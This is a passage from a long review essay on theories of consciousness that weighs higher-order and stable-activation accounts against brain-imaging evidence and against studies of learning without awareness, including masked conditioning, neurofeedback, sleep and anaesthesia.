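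This seems to conflict with Vinter and Perruchet's example of the listener who hears an unknown language from the first syllable. The grammar model suggests a possible answer, since its betting part had learned on other material and could assess a new first network at once. Likewise, an adult who has descriptions of sounds in general could experience foreign speech immediately, but begin to experience its words only as she learned them. Vinter and Perruchet would agree about the words. They disagree with Cleeremans about a brain that has not yet learned any descriptions, which on his view has no experiences.

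Some evidence suggests that practice can remove things from awareness. Cleeremans and colleagues mention a puzzle in which people count the letter F in a passage. Skilled readers often miss the ones in short words such as "of", because they no longer process these words letter by letter. But expertise can also add to experience. A wine taster, for example, notices flavours that a beginner misses. Awareness of any particular content may therefore rise and then fall with practice, while experience as a whole grows richer.

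Nothing in the digits simulation corresponds to the fall. The second network's bets were still improving with the first network's accuracy at the end of training, when the first network no longer made mistakes. Cleeremans explains the fading by saying that people stop needing the description or turn their attention elsewhere. This works for walking, but colour vision is harder to explain. Few abilities get more practice, yet a ripe tomato still looks vividly red to an adult. He can say that attention keeps the colour vivid, but then attention, rather than the stage of learning, determines how much of it a person experiences.

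### Infants and animals

The most obvious objection is that some creatures seem to have experiences although they know very little about themselves. A newborn who cries when a nurse pricks her heel appears to be in pain, and she has had hardly any time to learn about her own states. O'Brien and Opie thought even fish might have experiences.

Cleeremans and colleagues reply in effect that self-description can be very simple. It need not be conscious, use concepts or involve the prefrontal cortex, and it can take place in a small part of the brain. On this view, a baby can be in pain without thinking that she is. A defender could add that a fetus's brain may begin to learn about its own activity before birth.

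Other parts of the account make this reply harder to use. Cleeremans and colleagues also say that experience depends on enormous processing resources and on a social environment rich enough to provide models of oneself. A newborn has had little social contact, and many octopuses live almost entirely alone. They say it is an open empirical question which organisms meet the conditions. They could improve the theory by requiring social life only for self-awareness, and not for pain or the sight of red, but they would also have to give up their claim that the inner loop depends causally on the other two.

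Experiments on animals cannot easily settle the matter. In some experiments, an animal can skip a difficult trial instead of risking a wrong answer. An animal that skips the difficult trials might be monitoring its own uncertainty, or it might have learned that certain stimuli rarely lead to a reward. Even if it is monitoring itself, it may not represent its state *as* a representation, which the 2020 account requires of a metarepresentation. If the account relaxed this requirement, more animals would qualify, but the betting networks would also come closer to qualifying.

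### Betting without feeling

Like almost everyone else, Cleeremans doesn't think the betting networks feel anything. He argues that their designers gave them their task, whereas a conscious system must learn about its states by itself as it develops. It must also have emotions that motivate it to survive, find food or mate. In his view, a thermostat that reported its own temperature readings would not be conscious, because it would not prefer one temperature to another.

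This answer relies mostly on caring, rather than self-description, to explain experience. If caring means having feelings, the theory explains experience by assuming it. If caring means only that some states make a system more likely to act in certain ways, an engineer could add it to a betting network by giving some of its states a high numerical value and letting the network learn to seek them. The network would then describe its states and prefer some to others, but we could still reasonably doubt that it felt anything.

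Cleeremans considers a similar case, an agent that has memories and emotional values but no experiences. He grants that one can imagine such an agent, but says it would be a mere simulation. He thinks any real agent that had developed its own motives would have experiences much like ours, because what it is like to see red consists entirely of the emotions and associations that red has for a person. But two people can have quite different associations with red and still, for all anyone knows, see the same colour. A person can also see an unfamiliar shade despite having few associations with it.

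## Evidence on stable brain activity and awareness

Cleeremans thinks that experience requires a stable activation pattern and a learned description of it, whereas O'Brien and Opie think that the pattern is enough. O'Brien and Opie's theory is easier to refute because it identifies experiences with stable patterns that represent something, so neither can occur without the other. Researchers can look for experience without stability by recording brain activity while people see things, and for stability without experience by studying information that affects people who say they are unaware of it.

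### Patterns for seen and unseen pictures

Schurger and colleagues (2010), in *Reproducibility Distinguishes Conscious from Nonconscious Neural Representations*, scanned 12 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through blood flow. They were shown line drawings of faces and houses in two equally bright colours. When both eyes received the same colours, the drawing was visible. When one eye received the reverse colours, the two images fused into a yellowish square and the drawing disappeared. On each trial, participants said whether they had seen a face or a house, guessing if necessary, and bet on their answer.

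Participants were nearly always right about visible drawings and always bet high on them. They were right about invisible drawings 54 per cent of the time, and bet no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Yet a computer program could classify the drawings from activity in the temporal lobes with 63 per cent accuracy for visible drawings and 58 per cent for invisible ones, so the brain had registered something about drawings that people did not see.

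The researchers then asked how similar the patterns were from one trial to the next. They treated each pattern as an arrow whose length is the overall strength of the activity and whose direction reflects the relative levels at different places. For example, the pattern (6, 8) has the same direction as (3, 4) but is twice as strong, while (4, 3) is as strong as (3, 4) but differs in direction by about 16 degrees. In the places that carried information about invisible drawings, the direction varied less between trials when the drawing was visible, and the strength did not differ. In the places most informative about visible drawings, visibility did not affect the variation.

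Schurger and colleagues suggest that conscious patterns may recur because they are the settled states of recurrent networks. But a pattern can recur without being stable, as Biyu He explains in *Robust, Transient Neural Dynamics during Conscious Perception* (2018). The table illustrates the difference with invented patterns.

| | Trial 1, early | Trial 1, late | Trial 2, early | Trial 2, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
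| Stable but not reproducible | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Reproducible but not stable | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |

O'Brien and Opie's theory requires stable brain activity, but a scanner that takes an image every two seconds cannot detect a pattern that stays stable for 50 milliseconds.

The best direct evidence that stability accompanies experience comes from *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived* (2015), in which Schurger's group later measured stability within single trials. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons millisecond by millisecond, while people watched for stimuli at the threshold of visibility. After a stimulus appeared, patterns of brain activity became more alike across trials. The patterns then varied less across seen trials than across unseen ones, and at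 the same time became steadier within each seen trial. This steadiness alone could classify individual trials as seen or unseen. The group also applied the measure to the brain waves of patients with disorders of consciousness who were listening to sounds, and found that it varied with the patients' diagnosed level of consciousness. Differences in signal strength did not explain the results.

### Faster and slower at once

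Salti, Monto and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a program to work out a stimulus's location from MEG recordings at one moment and tested it on recordings from other moments. If the pattern of activity stays the same, a program trained at 300 milliseconds should still work at 500. The program worked better across moments when people had not seen the stimulus. Activity for seen stimuli went through a series of brief stages from about 270 milliseconds, whereas activity for unseen ones lingered and slowly faded.

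The lingering activity looks like a stable pattern without an experience. However, a pattern that fades from (6, 8) to (3, 4) keeps the same direction while every firing rate halves. O'Brien and Opie require constant firing rates, so they can deny that such a pattern is stable. If they do, they can't use a measure of direction alone, like the one in the 2015 study by Schurger's group, to test their definition.

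Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, found a likely reason for the conflict. They showed 11 people a faint tilted grating for 33 to 67 milliseconds. People reported seeing it on 49 per cent of trials. When they denied seeing it, they still guessed the tilt correctly 62 per cent of the time. The researchers treated the signals from 273 MEG sensors as a point moving through a space and measured its speed. The point would stay still if the pattern of activity were stable.

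The answer depended on the frequency of the activity. In activity slower than 5 cycles per second, the point sped up much more on seen trials, reaching its top speed at about 400 milliseconds and returning to normal after about a second. In activity from 5 to 15 cycles per second, it slowed down only on seen trials, between about 250 milliseconds and 1.25 seconds. Activity from 15 to 30 cycles behaved similarly, and above 30 cycles seen and unseen trials did not differ. Seen trials were therefore less stable in the slowest activity but more stable from 5 to 30 cycles per second.

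Biyu He gives more weight to the slow activity, because her group could reliably tell seen from unseen on single trials only from that activity. She concludes that conscious perception is reproducible but transient, meaning that the brain goes through much the same sequence of states each time without settling. This would contradict O'Brien and Opie if the sequence occurred in a single network. But at 5 cycles per second, one cycle lasts 200 milliseconds, which is long enough for a small network to settle several times. If many networks settle one after another, the pattern across the whole head will keep changing even though each network is briefly stable. Also, slow activity being the best indicator of whether an experience occurred does not show that it makes up the experience.

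The slowing at higher frequencies is also open to doubt. *The Relationship between Trial-by-Trial Variability and Oscillations of Cortical Population Activity* reports that when MEG patterns vary less across trials, the rhythms between roughly 8 and 30 cycles per second also weaken, and that the two changes are tightly coupled. A weaker rhythm moves the point less, whether or not any network has settled. The effect isn't necessarily an artefact, because the weakening might itself help the cortex form steadier representations, but its cause is uncertain.

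Brain activity also differs between seen and unseen trials before the stimulus appears. Baria and colleagues could tell the two apart from slow activity up to a second before the grating. Koenig and He (2025), in *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception*, examined two further sets of MEG recordings and found that slow activity and faster rhythms independently influence whether people will see a stimulus. One would expect this of a network whose end state depends on its starting state. Some of the difference after the stimulus may therefore be left over from before it and unrelated to the experience.

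### Looking at a face for a second and a half

All these experiments used brief stimuli. O'Brien and Opie's theory implies that when someone looks at a still picture for longer, some network should hold a stable pattern, or keep returning to it, for as long as the experience lasts. The Cogitate consortium collected the most extensive data on this point while testing two other theories. Supporters of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, predicted activity at the back of the cortex that lasts as long as the percept. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, a neural version of Baars's model, predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appears and another when it disappears, with the content stored without sustained activity in between.

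*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had fMRI, 102 had MEG, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Supporters of the two theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for a few targets. The main analyses of duration used pictures that were irrelevant to the task.

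The electrodes gave the clearest results. At the back of the brain, 194 of 657 electrodes responded to the pictures, but the activity lasted as long as the picture at only 25 of them. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, responded to every category, and the other 13 were selective for one category, usually faces. Of the 53 electrodes that were selective for faces, 8 stayed active for as long as the face was shown, and most of the rest responded only when the face first appeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts.

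Ferrante and colleagues also tested how long the activity carried information about what people saw. Across the electrodes at the back of the brain, faces and objects remained distinguishable for about as long as the picture was shown, and a program trained on patterns from one moment could classify patterns from other moments. But information about which way a face was turned was weak and gone after half a second, even when the face was shown for one and a half seconds.

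So few lasting responses are compatible with O'Brien and Opie's theory, on which a single stable network is enough for an experience. The turned face is harder to explain, because people looking at a face in profile presumably continue to see it in profile, so some network should have kept representing its direction. The electrodes may have missed that network, since they cover only part of the cortex and surgeons place them for medical reasons. Or the experience may have continued without a stable pattern for direction. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also included no unseen pictures, so the lasting activity could not be compared with activity for pictures people did not see.

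The consortium also tested integrated information theory's prediction that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas selective for faces or objects for as long as the picture was shown, but they did not. This result does not affect O'Brien and Opie's theory, which does not require different networks to fire in step. It is harder to reconcile with Grossberg's theory, which describes resonating neurons as synchronised.

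### Priming from the neglected side

After damage to the right parietal lobe, some people ignore the left half of space, a disorder called unilateral neglect. Zorzi and Umiltà, psychologists who commented on O'Brien and Opie's article, thought that neglect provides examples of stable brain activity without experience. They described a 1992 study in which Anna Berti and Giacomo Rizzolatti showed patients with severe neglect pictures of objects on their neglected side. The patients were unaware of the pictures but responded faster to a related object on the other side. This effect, called priming, also occurred when the two pictures looked different and shared only a category. In 1993 Elisabetta Làdavas and colleagues reported on a patient who could not read words on his left, guess what they meant or even detect that letters were there. A word on that side still sped up his response to an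 associated word on the right.

Zorzi and Umiltà argue as follows:

1. The priming depended on meaning, so the patient's brain must have represented what the unnoticed picture or word meant.
2. According to O'Brien and Opie, this representation must be either a stable pattern or something stored in the connections.
3. Stored connections cannot explain the priming. In connectionist models, a word primes a related one by leaving behind activity that overlaps with the related word's pattern.
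4. The representation was therefore a stable pattern of activity.
5. The patient did not experience it, so stable activity is not sufficient for experience.

Step 4 is the weak one, because Zorzi and Umiltà infer that the activity was stable from its effect on behaviour, and unsettled activity can affect behaviour too. O'Brien and Opie reply that the damage may stop a network from settling while still letting it come close. If the next stimulus has a similar pattern, the network is already near that pattern and settles sooner. With the weights for pattern A, for example, the four-unit network needs one flip to reach A from (1, 1, −1, 1), but at least two from (1, 1, 1, 1). Zorzi and Umiltà had themselves mentioned a theory that neglected stimuli produce poor-quality representations, and had suggested that poor quality might mean failing to become stable.

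O'Brien and Opie explain priming in healthy people the same way, saying that the stimulus is too brief or too faint for the network to settle. Velmans cites a 1984 experiment by John Groeger that tests the limits of this explanation. People completed the sentence "She looked ____ in her new coat" with either "smug" or "cosy" while the word "snug" played in the other ear. When "snug" was just loud enough to detect, they tended to choose "smug", which resembles it in form. When it was too quiet to detect, they tended to choose "cosy", which resembles it in meaning. If a network for meanings came close to "snug" without reaching it, that could lead people to choose "cosy". It is less obvious why the meaning should lose its influence when the word is louder and the network has a better chance of settling.

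#### How long the priming should last

If partial settling explains priming from an unseen stimulus, the priming should be short-lived. Within a few hundred milliseconds at most, a network close to a stable state should either reach it, which would produce an experience, or lose its input and drift away. The benefit should therefore shrink quickly as the gap before the second stimulus grows. O'Brien and Opie point out that in many priming experiments the second stimulus follows immediately or very soon. If the benefit survived a gap of several seconds, they would need a different explanation, such as a brief change in the synapses. Their theory allows for unconscious changes of that kind.

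Another difficulty is that neglect typically follows damage to the parietal lobe, whereas the networks that recognise objects and words lie largely elsewhere and may be intact. O'Brien and Opie would have to show that these networks need parietal input to settle into stable activity. Researchers could investigate this by recording from a patient's visual areas while pictures appear on each side.

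O'Brien and Opie's second reply is that the patient may have experienced the picture but been unable to report it, because the damage cut communication between parts of the brain. This is possible, but together the two replies let the theory fit either result. If recordings showed that the network had not settled, partial settling would explain the priming, and if they showed that it had, the patient could have had an unreported experience. Neglect would test the theory only if O'Brien and Opie said in advance what sign, other than the stable activity itself, would reveal an unreported experience.

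### Remembering something unseen

Partial settling cannot explain memory that lasts for seconds. In 2011 David Soto and colleagues reported that people did slightly better than chance at recalling the tilt of a grating after five seconds, although they said they had not seen it. Later fMRI studies suggested that the prefrontal cortex might be involved.

Such a small effect could come from a few mistakes in the reports. Suppose people saw the grating on 6 of every 100 trials they called unseen, and guessed between two answers on the other 94. They would get 6 + 47, or 53, right without any unconscious memory. Brain activity on some of the correct "unseen" trials should then resemble activity on seen trials. People might also guess the tilt as soon as the grating has gone and consciously remember their guess for five seconds. Only the original perception would then have been unconscious.

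If unconscious memory is real, whether the brain stores it in activity matters a great deal to O'Brien and Opie's identity claim. King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016), in *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information*, used MEG and machine learning to look for such activity. They found that high-level areas of the cortex can partly maintain unseen stimuli, and they proposed revising theories of awareness to allow for this. If the activity is stable but not experienced, it is a counterexample to the identity claim. But machine learning can also extract information from a changing or fading pattern, so partial maintenance does not prove stability.

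Alternatively, synapses may hold the information while the neurons are quiet. A burst of activity could briefly strengthen the synapses it passes through, and a later signal could then bring the pattern back. The four-unit network, which has stored A, (1, 1, −1, −1), and B, (1, −1, 1, −1), equally strongly, can show how. Suppose a cue sets unit 1 to 1 and unit 4 to −1, the values both patterns share, and leaves the other two units at 0. Units 2 and 3 then receive inputs of exactly 0, which favours neither pattern. Now suppose that a recent, unnoticed occurrence of A has made A's contribution to the weights 10 per cent larger, and that there was no activity during the delay before the cue. The same cue now gives unit 2 an input of 0.2 and unit 3 an input of −0.2, and the network settles into A.

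O'Brien and Opie could accept this kind of memory without changing their theory, because they already treat the weights as unconscious. It fits their theory less well when supporters of the workspace theory use it to explain how people go on *seeing* a picture between the two prefrontal bursts. If an experience is a pattern of activity, it cannot continue while its only trace is in the synapses. Because the Cogitate data show lasting responses at the back of the brain, O'Brien and Opie do not have to rely on silent storage to explain why people continue to see the picture.

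It is hard to tell from recordings alone whether activity or synapses hold information during the delay. Activity may be present but too weak for the instruments to detect, and any activity that researchers do find may reflect a conscious guess, attention or preparation for the answer.

### Limits of recordings and reports

O'Brien and Opie's claim is about each network separately, but even good recordings combine the activity of many networks. Suppose one sensor picks up two networks. If the activity of one rises from 10 to 20 to 30 while that of the other falls from 30 to 20 to 10, the sensor registers a constant 40, although neither network is stable. If one network instead holds steady at 20 while the other goes from 10 to 30 to 50, the sensor registers 30, 50 and 70, and the stable pattern doesn't show up in the recording. Electrodes inside the skull pool less activity than MEG sensors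 outside it, but each electrode still picks up activity from large numbers of neurons.

Pooling also affects research that looks for attractors directly. Englert, Kincses and colleagues (2024; final version 2026) built a model much like Hopfield's, in which each unit is a whole brain region, in *Functional connectivity-based attractor dynamics of the human brain*. They estimated the weights from how activity in different regions varies together in fMRI, let the model settle, and found that it could predict features of brain activity at rest, during tasks and in illness. This supports the idea that attractors help to organise activity across the whole brain. But the model's weights are symmetric, which favours settling, and a stable state of whole regions is little evidence that the small networks inside them have settled. The study also did not compare what people were and were not aware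 of.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the Cogitate results reveal more about measurement problems than about the theories. It makes a partial exception for the missing prefrontal burst when a picture disappeared. Poor sensitivity cannot explain this absence, because the same sites responded strongly when the picture appeared. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates. Researchers can record from many individual neurons at once in animals, so they could check whether the neurons of a particular network fire at a constant rate. But they would have to infer what the animal experiences from its behaviour.

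People who have to report whether they saw a stimulus also think about it, remember it and prepare an answer. Cohen and colleagues (2024) warn that these later processes may make the neural basis of awareness look larger than it is. A steadier pattern of brain activity on seen trials might therefore reflect the decision to say "seen". Some researchers avoid this problem by not asking for reports, as the Cogitate consortium did for most of its pictures. This works when a picture is so clear that nobody doubts people saw it. With a faint grating or a picture on the neglected side, the report is the main evidence that there was no experience, but a person may say "unseen" after a glimpse too brief or vague to be worth mentioning.

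## Evidence on learning without awareness

Unreliable reports also complicate the search for learning without experience. Such learning would count against Perruchet and Vinter's claim that people build new representations only from conscious ones. A good counterexample would have to show lasting learning about a stimulus, and a sensitive test of awareness would have to confirm that the learner never experienced it. The learner should also form a new representation, such as a word or a rule, rather than just detect something familiar more easily.

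Much research on "unconscious learning" studies implicit learning, in which people see or hear the material perfectly well but cannot say what regularity they have picked up. Perruchet and Vinter can accept this kind of learning. The adults who coloured pictures while an artificial language played in the background may have had no idea that they were learning words, but they could hear the syllables. Learning from material that people did not experience at all would be a much greater threat to Perruchet and Vinter's theory. It would threaten O'Brien and Opie's theory less, because they can allow unsettled activity, which they regard as unconscious, to change connection weights.

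### Awareness tests that miss awareness

Contextual cuing, a common implicit learning task, shows how easily a test can miss awareness. People look for a T among several L's and report which way it is turned. Some arrangements are repeated throughout the experiment, and people gradually find the T faster in these than in new ones. At the end, they see the repeated arrangements mixed with new ones and say which they recognise. If they do no better than chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

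Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 181 awareness tests from 73 studies of this task. Awareness was not statistically significant in 78.5 per cent of the tests. But it was significant in the other 21.5 per cent, and no more than about 5 per cent would be expected to reach significance by chance if no participants had been aware. Where the studies gave enough detail, scores were on average 0.31 standard deviations above chance.

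The typical test had only 16 participants. With an effect size of 0.31, a sample that small gives a significant result about 21 per cent of the time, so most such tests would miss real awareness. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take 84 participants.

The effect is small partly because the recognition test is short. Suppose a participant sees 12 old arrangements and 12 new ones, recognises two of the old ones and guesses about the rest. On average she will say "old" to 7 of the old arrangements (the two she knows and half of the other ten) and to 6 of the new ones. Random guessing can easily hide a difference of one answer. The search task measures her speed on hundreds of trials, so it can reveal the effect of the same two memories. Longer recognition tests detect awareness more often. In one experiment, awareness was not significant with 24 test trials but was with 96.

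Vadillo and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the learning in these experiments was conscious. By their own calculations, most of the individual results favoured the absence of awareness, though none strongly. An average above zero also doesn't show that every participant was aware of everything she had learned. The review does show that these experiments cannot establish that participants were unaware. *Unconscious or underpowered?* raises the same concern about another search task, in which the target appears more often in some places than in others.

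### Choosing the unaware participants afterwards

Some researchers try to avoid this problem by analysing only the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. Learning in these participants would suggest that they learned unconsciously, but the method can produce this result even when all the learning is conscious.

Suppose that 100 out of 200 participants know a regularity and respond 100 milliseconds faster because of it. The other 100 do not know it and respond no faster. Each participant answers one yes-or-no question about the regularity. Those who know it are right 70 per cent of the time, because they are sometimes unsure or careless, and the others guess. The wrong answers come from 30 people who know the regularity and 50 who do not. If a researcher classifies these 80 people as unaware, the group appears to respond 37.5 milliseconds faster on average (30 ×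 100 ÷ 80), although only conscious knowledge made anyone faster. On a second, similar question, the same 80 people would get 57.5 per cent right.

This is an example of regression to the mean. People who score extremely low on one noisy measure tend to score closer to the average on another. Shanks (2016) explains in *Regressive research* that this must happen whenever two measures correlate imperfectly. In a simulation by Vadillo and colleagues, a single memory determined both speed and awareness, apart from random error. Simulated participants gained 100 milliseconds on average, and those with no measurable awareness still gained about 70.

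Shanks's main example is a much-cited 1998 experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire. One sound came before a puff of air to the eye and another did not, and people learned to blink at the first. Clark and Squire classified people as unaware if they correctly answered 12 or fewer of 17 questions about the sounds and the puff. If each question had two possible answers, a person who knew nothing would get about 8 or 9 right by guessing, so the "unaware" group could easily have included people who knew something.

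Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, propose a possible solution to the problem of regression to the mean. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* recommends looking for dissociations instead of selecting participants or trials. For instance, if a change in the experiment made people learn more but notice less, a single conscious memory could hardly explain both effects.

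The criticism is limited because above-chance performance on an awareness test does not prove awareness either. A participant may choose the right answer on a hunch that comes from unconscious knowledge. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* acknowledges this possibility but argues that if unconscious knowledge can raise the score, the test is a poor measure of awareness whatever the result, and researchers can no longer cite a low score as proof that learning was unconscious.

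### Motion too weak to see

In perceptual learning, practice makes people better at detecting or distinguishing simple features. In *Perceptual learning without perception* (2001), Takeo Watanabe and colleagues reported that this can happen with a feature people do not notice. Participants identified letters while dots moved in the background. According to innovations-report's *Subliminal sights educate brain*, 5 per cent of the dots moved consistently in one direction without the participants realising it. After 25 days, the researchers tested them with 10 per cent of the dots moving together, enough for people to detect. Participants were 20 per cent better than normal at seeing the direction they had been exposed to.

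The effect lasted long enough to appear in a separate test, and the participants had no reason to look for the motion. It may have arisen because success at the letter task triggered a reward signal in the brain, which strengthened whatever else was active at the time. *Perceptual learning of task-irrelevant features depends on the sensory context* reports that learning from subliminal features had appeared almost exclusively when the features coincided with such signals. But it also reports an effect of motion that people could not see and that never coincided with the signals, so exposure alone may sometimes be enough.

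*Perceptually unidentifiable stimuli influence cortical processing and behavioral performance* reports similar evidence from animals. Two monkeys judged whether a picture had rotated by a few degrees, and they did better with pictures they had previously been shown below the threshold for identification than with new ones. Each picture was familiar to one monkey and new to the other, so the result did not depend on some pictures being easier.

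Not every sense seems to work this way. In *Differential modification of perceptual thresholds by prolonged near threshold motion*, healthy adults who underwent rotations too slow to feel got no better or worse at detecting rotation. Even slower rotations, tried on nine people, also produced no significant change. Vadillo and colleagues' criticism applies too, since a sample of nine could easily miss a real effect.

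Watanabe's result is good evidence that people can learn about a feature they do not notice. It is weaker evidence against Perruchet and Vinter, because the participants could see the dots, but not that some of them moved together. They also already had neurons that respond to motion in every direction, and the training may only have tuned some of these more finely. Perruchet and Vinter could describe this tuning as a change in the unconscious processes that produce experience, but to be consistent they would have to admit that these processes can learn from something that was never part of an experience.

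### Choosing between cues hidden by a mask

Masked cues are a more direct test, because people report not seeing them at all. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) showed 20 people unfamiliar symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masks. One symbol meant that a risky response would win a pound, another that it would lose a pound, and a third that nothing would happen. Participants could see the outcomes, and the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

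Participants won £7.50 on average and were choosing correctly 63 per cent of the time by the end. When they saw the symbols unmasked, they preferred those that had predicted rewards to those that had predicted losses. To test awareness, the researchers showed two masked symbols in a row and asked whether they looked different. Participants were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

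This awareness test is better than most, because each person completed 120 trials. But the two symbols appeared three seconds apart, so people had to remember a glimpse of one and compare it with the other. Someone might use a fragment of a single symbol to choose a response and still fail the awareness test. The researchers excluded two further people who could describe parts of the symbols, and both had won unusually large amounts. Among the remaining 20, the correlation between winnings and awareness scores was 0.26, which was not significant. With so few people, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

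Later attempts to replicate the result have mostly failed. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, made the task more sensitive and found evidence that no unconscious learning took place. They also tested a version where the hidden cue, the response and the reward overlapped in time, and again found no evidence of unconscious learning. The group then published a registered replication, a study whose plan is reviewed by a journal before the data are collected. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the replication as failed in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

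Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, compared masked and visible symbols in the same people. They measured learning by d′, which is zero when people respond to good and bad symbols alike. It was 2.90 for visible symbols and 0.03 for masked ones. They calculated that the masked result was about 17 times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned. They removed every trial on which a participant identified a feature of the masked symbol correctly and with some confidence, and excluded 12 of the 38 participants for having too many such trials. Shanks criticises this kind of selection, but it tends to make unconscious learning appear where there is none, so the result is more convincing because they still found none.

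In another part of the experiment, after participants had learned what the visible symbols meant, the researchers masked the same symbols, and participants could no longer respond to them correctly. Skora and colleagues conclude that responding, like learning, requires awareness. But the masks may have left too little of the signal for the brain to tell the symbols apart. If so, the experiment would show that people cannot learn from a signal that barely reaches the relevant networks, and awareness might play no role.

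The results of two related studies could also reflect either awareness or signal strength. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, gave people 400 trials of practice in taking or passing up symbols that stood for ice creams. Among the 75 people in the analysis, visible symbols triggered the resulting habits, even when these had become unhelpful, but masked symbols did not. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, people's hearts slowed after mistakes when the symbols were visible, but not when they were hidden. To separate awareness from signal strength, researchers would need masked symbols that demonstrably produce some other effect, such as priming, but still fail to support learning.

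Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, did find that people learned from hidden cues if their attention was on the cue's location, but not if something briefly drew it away. This would be hard to reconcile with Perruchet and Vinter's view that people experience what they attend to. Jurchiș (2023) notes that Skora's group, unlike earlier researchers, adjusted the exposure for each person and checked awareness on every trial. These precautions make the negative results more credible and suggest that some people in the earlier experiments saw more than their tests revealed.

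Choosing an action may be harder to learn than an automatic reaction. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* finds that people's skin conductance, a sign of sweating, responds differently to a threatening cue and a safe one only once they can consciously tell the two apart. Their startle reflex can respond differently without that awareness. The article also re-examines an earlier experiment that seemed to show unconscious learning in skin conductance, and reports that 6 of the 10 supposedly unaware participants in that experiment had some knowledge of which cue was threatening.

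### Training brain activity that people cannot describe

In decoded neurofeedback, a computer program first learns to recognise the pattern of fMRI activity that goes with some stimulus. A participant then lies in the scanner without that stimulus and tries, for example, to make a disc on a screen grow. The disc grows when activity in the chosen brain area resembles the pattern more closely, but nobody tells the participant this.

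Wang, Tamaki and colleagues (2021), in *Visual perceptual learning of a primitive feature in human V1/V2*, used this method to study how people become more sensitive to motion, and attributed the learning to unconscious processing in the first visual areas of the cortex. *Neurofeedback*, a discussion of how someone might abuse the technique, describes an even more covert experiment. Its participants thought the researchers were studying how the brain processes rewards, and did not know that their own brain activity earned them the rewards. Some nevertheless came to produce the rewarded patterns more often.

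Participants' accounts of their strategies do little to explain such learning. *Delineating implicit and explicit processes in neurofeedback learning* reports that people describe quite different strategies, and that one study found no consistent relation between the strategies and how much people improved.

These experiments show that people can learn to control brain activity without knowing what they are controlling, but not that the activity was unconscious. A participant who produced the pattern for upward motion might have had a faint impression of something rising and seen no reason to connect it with the disc. O'Brien and Opie would expect such an impression if the activity settled into a pattern like the one that real motion produces. Perruchet and Vinter could add that the participant consciously saw the disc grow, and that this strengthened whatever was in her mind at the time.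 To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to ask participants on each trial whether they had any impression of the trained feature, not only ask them afterwards whether they had guessed the purpose of the experiment.

### Sleep and anaesthesia

In 2012 Anat Arzi and colleagues studied learning in sleepers, who do not consciously look for patterns or pick up fragments of a masked symbol. They played tones followed by pleasant or unpleasant smells. The sleepers began to sniff more deeply at tones paired with pleasant smells than at those paired with unpleasant ones, even when no smell followed. The difference persisted after they woke, although they did not know they had learned anything.

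In 2019, Marc Züst and colleagues played pairs of words to people in deep sleep. Each pair consisted of an invented word and a real one that gave its meaning. After waking, people guessed better than chance whether an invented word stood for something that would fit into a shoebox, but only if the second word of the pair had repeatedly coincided with a peak in the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Because the result comes from a subset of the pairs, independent replications would be especially valuable.

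People dream and forget most of their dreams, so a sleeper might also briefly experience a tone or a word and then forget it. Perruchet and Vinter could say that this happened, but they would need evidence for it beyond the learning itself.

General anaesthesia should make experience less likely. Claims that people learn under it are old, but the early evidence was poor. *Unconscious knowledge* describes an experiment by Levinson in which an anaesthetist said during each of ten operations that the patient's lips were too blue. A month later, under hypnosis, four of the patients repeated the words almost exactly, and another four vaguely remembered somebody talking. Researchers have since largely given up hypnosis as a test of memory because it is variable and poorly understood.

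Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem. In 2026 a team at Baylor College of Medicine reported on seven people who were about to have part of a temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. According to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*, surgeons inserted probes into the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and recorded hundreds of neurons while propofol kept the patients unconscious. Three of the patients, according to Nautilus' *Your brain can learn things when you're unconscious*, heard a repeated tone with occasional different ones. At first the neurons responded similarly to the rare and common tones, but over ten minutes their responses became clearly different.

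Other patients heard stories from a podcast. Some neurons fired more for nouns and others for verbs. Words with more similar meanings produced more similar activity, so the response to "cat" was closer to the response to "dog" than to the response to "pen". The activity also carried information about which word would come next. None of the patients remembered hearing anything.

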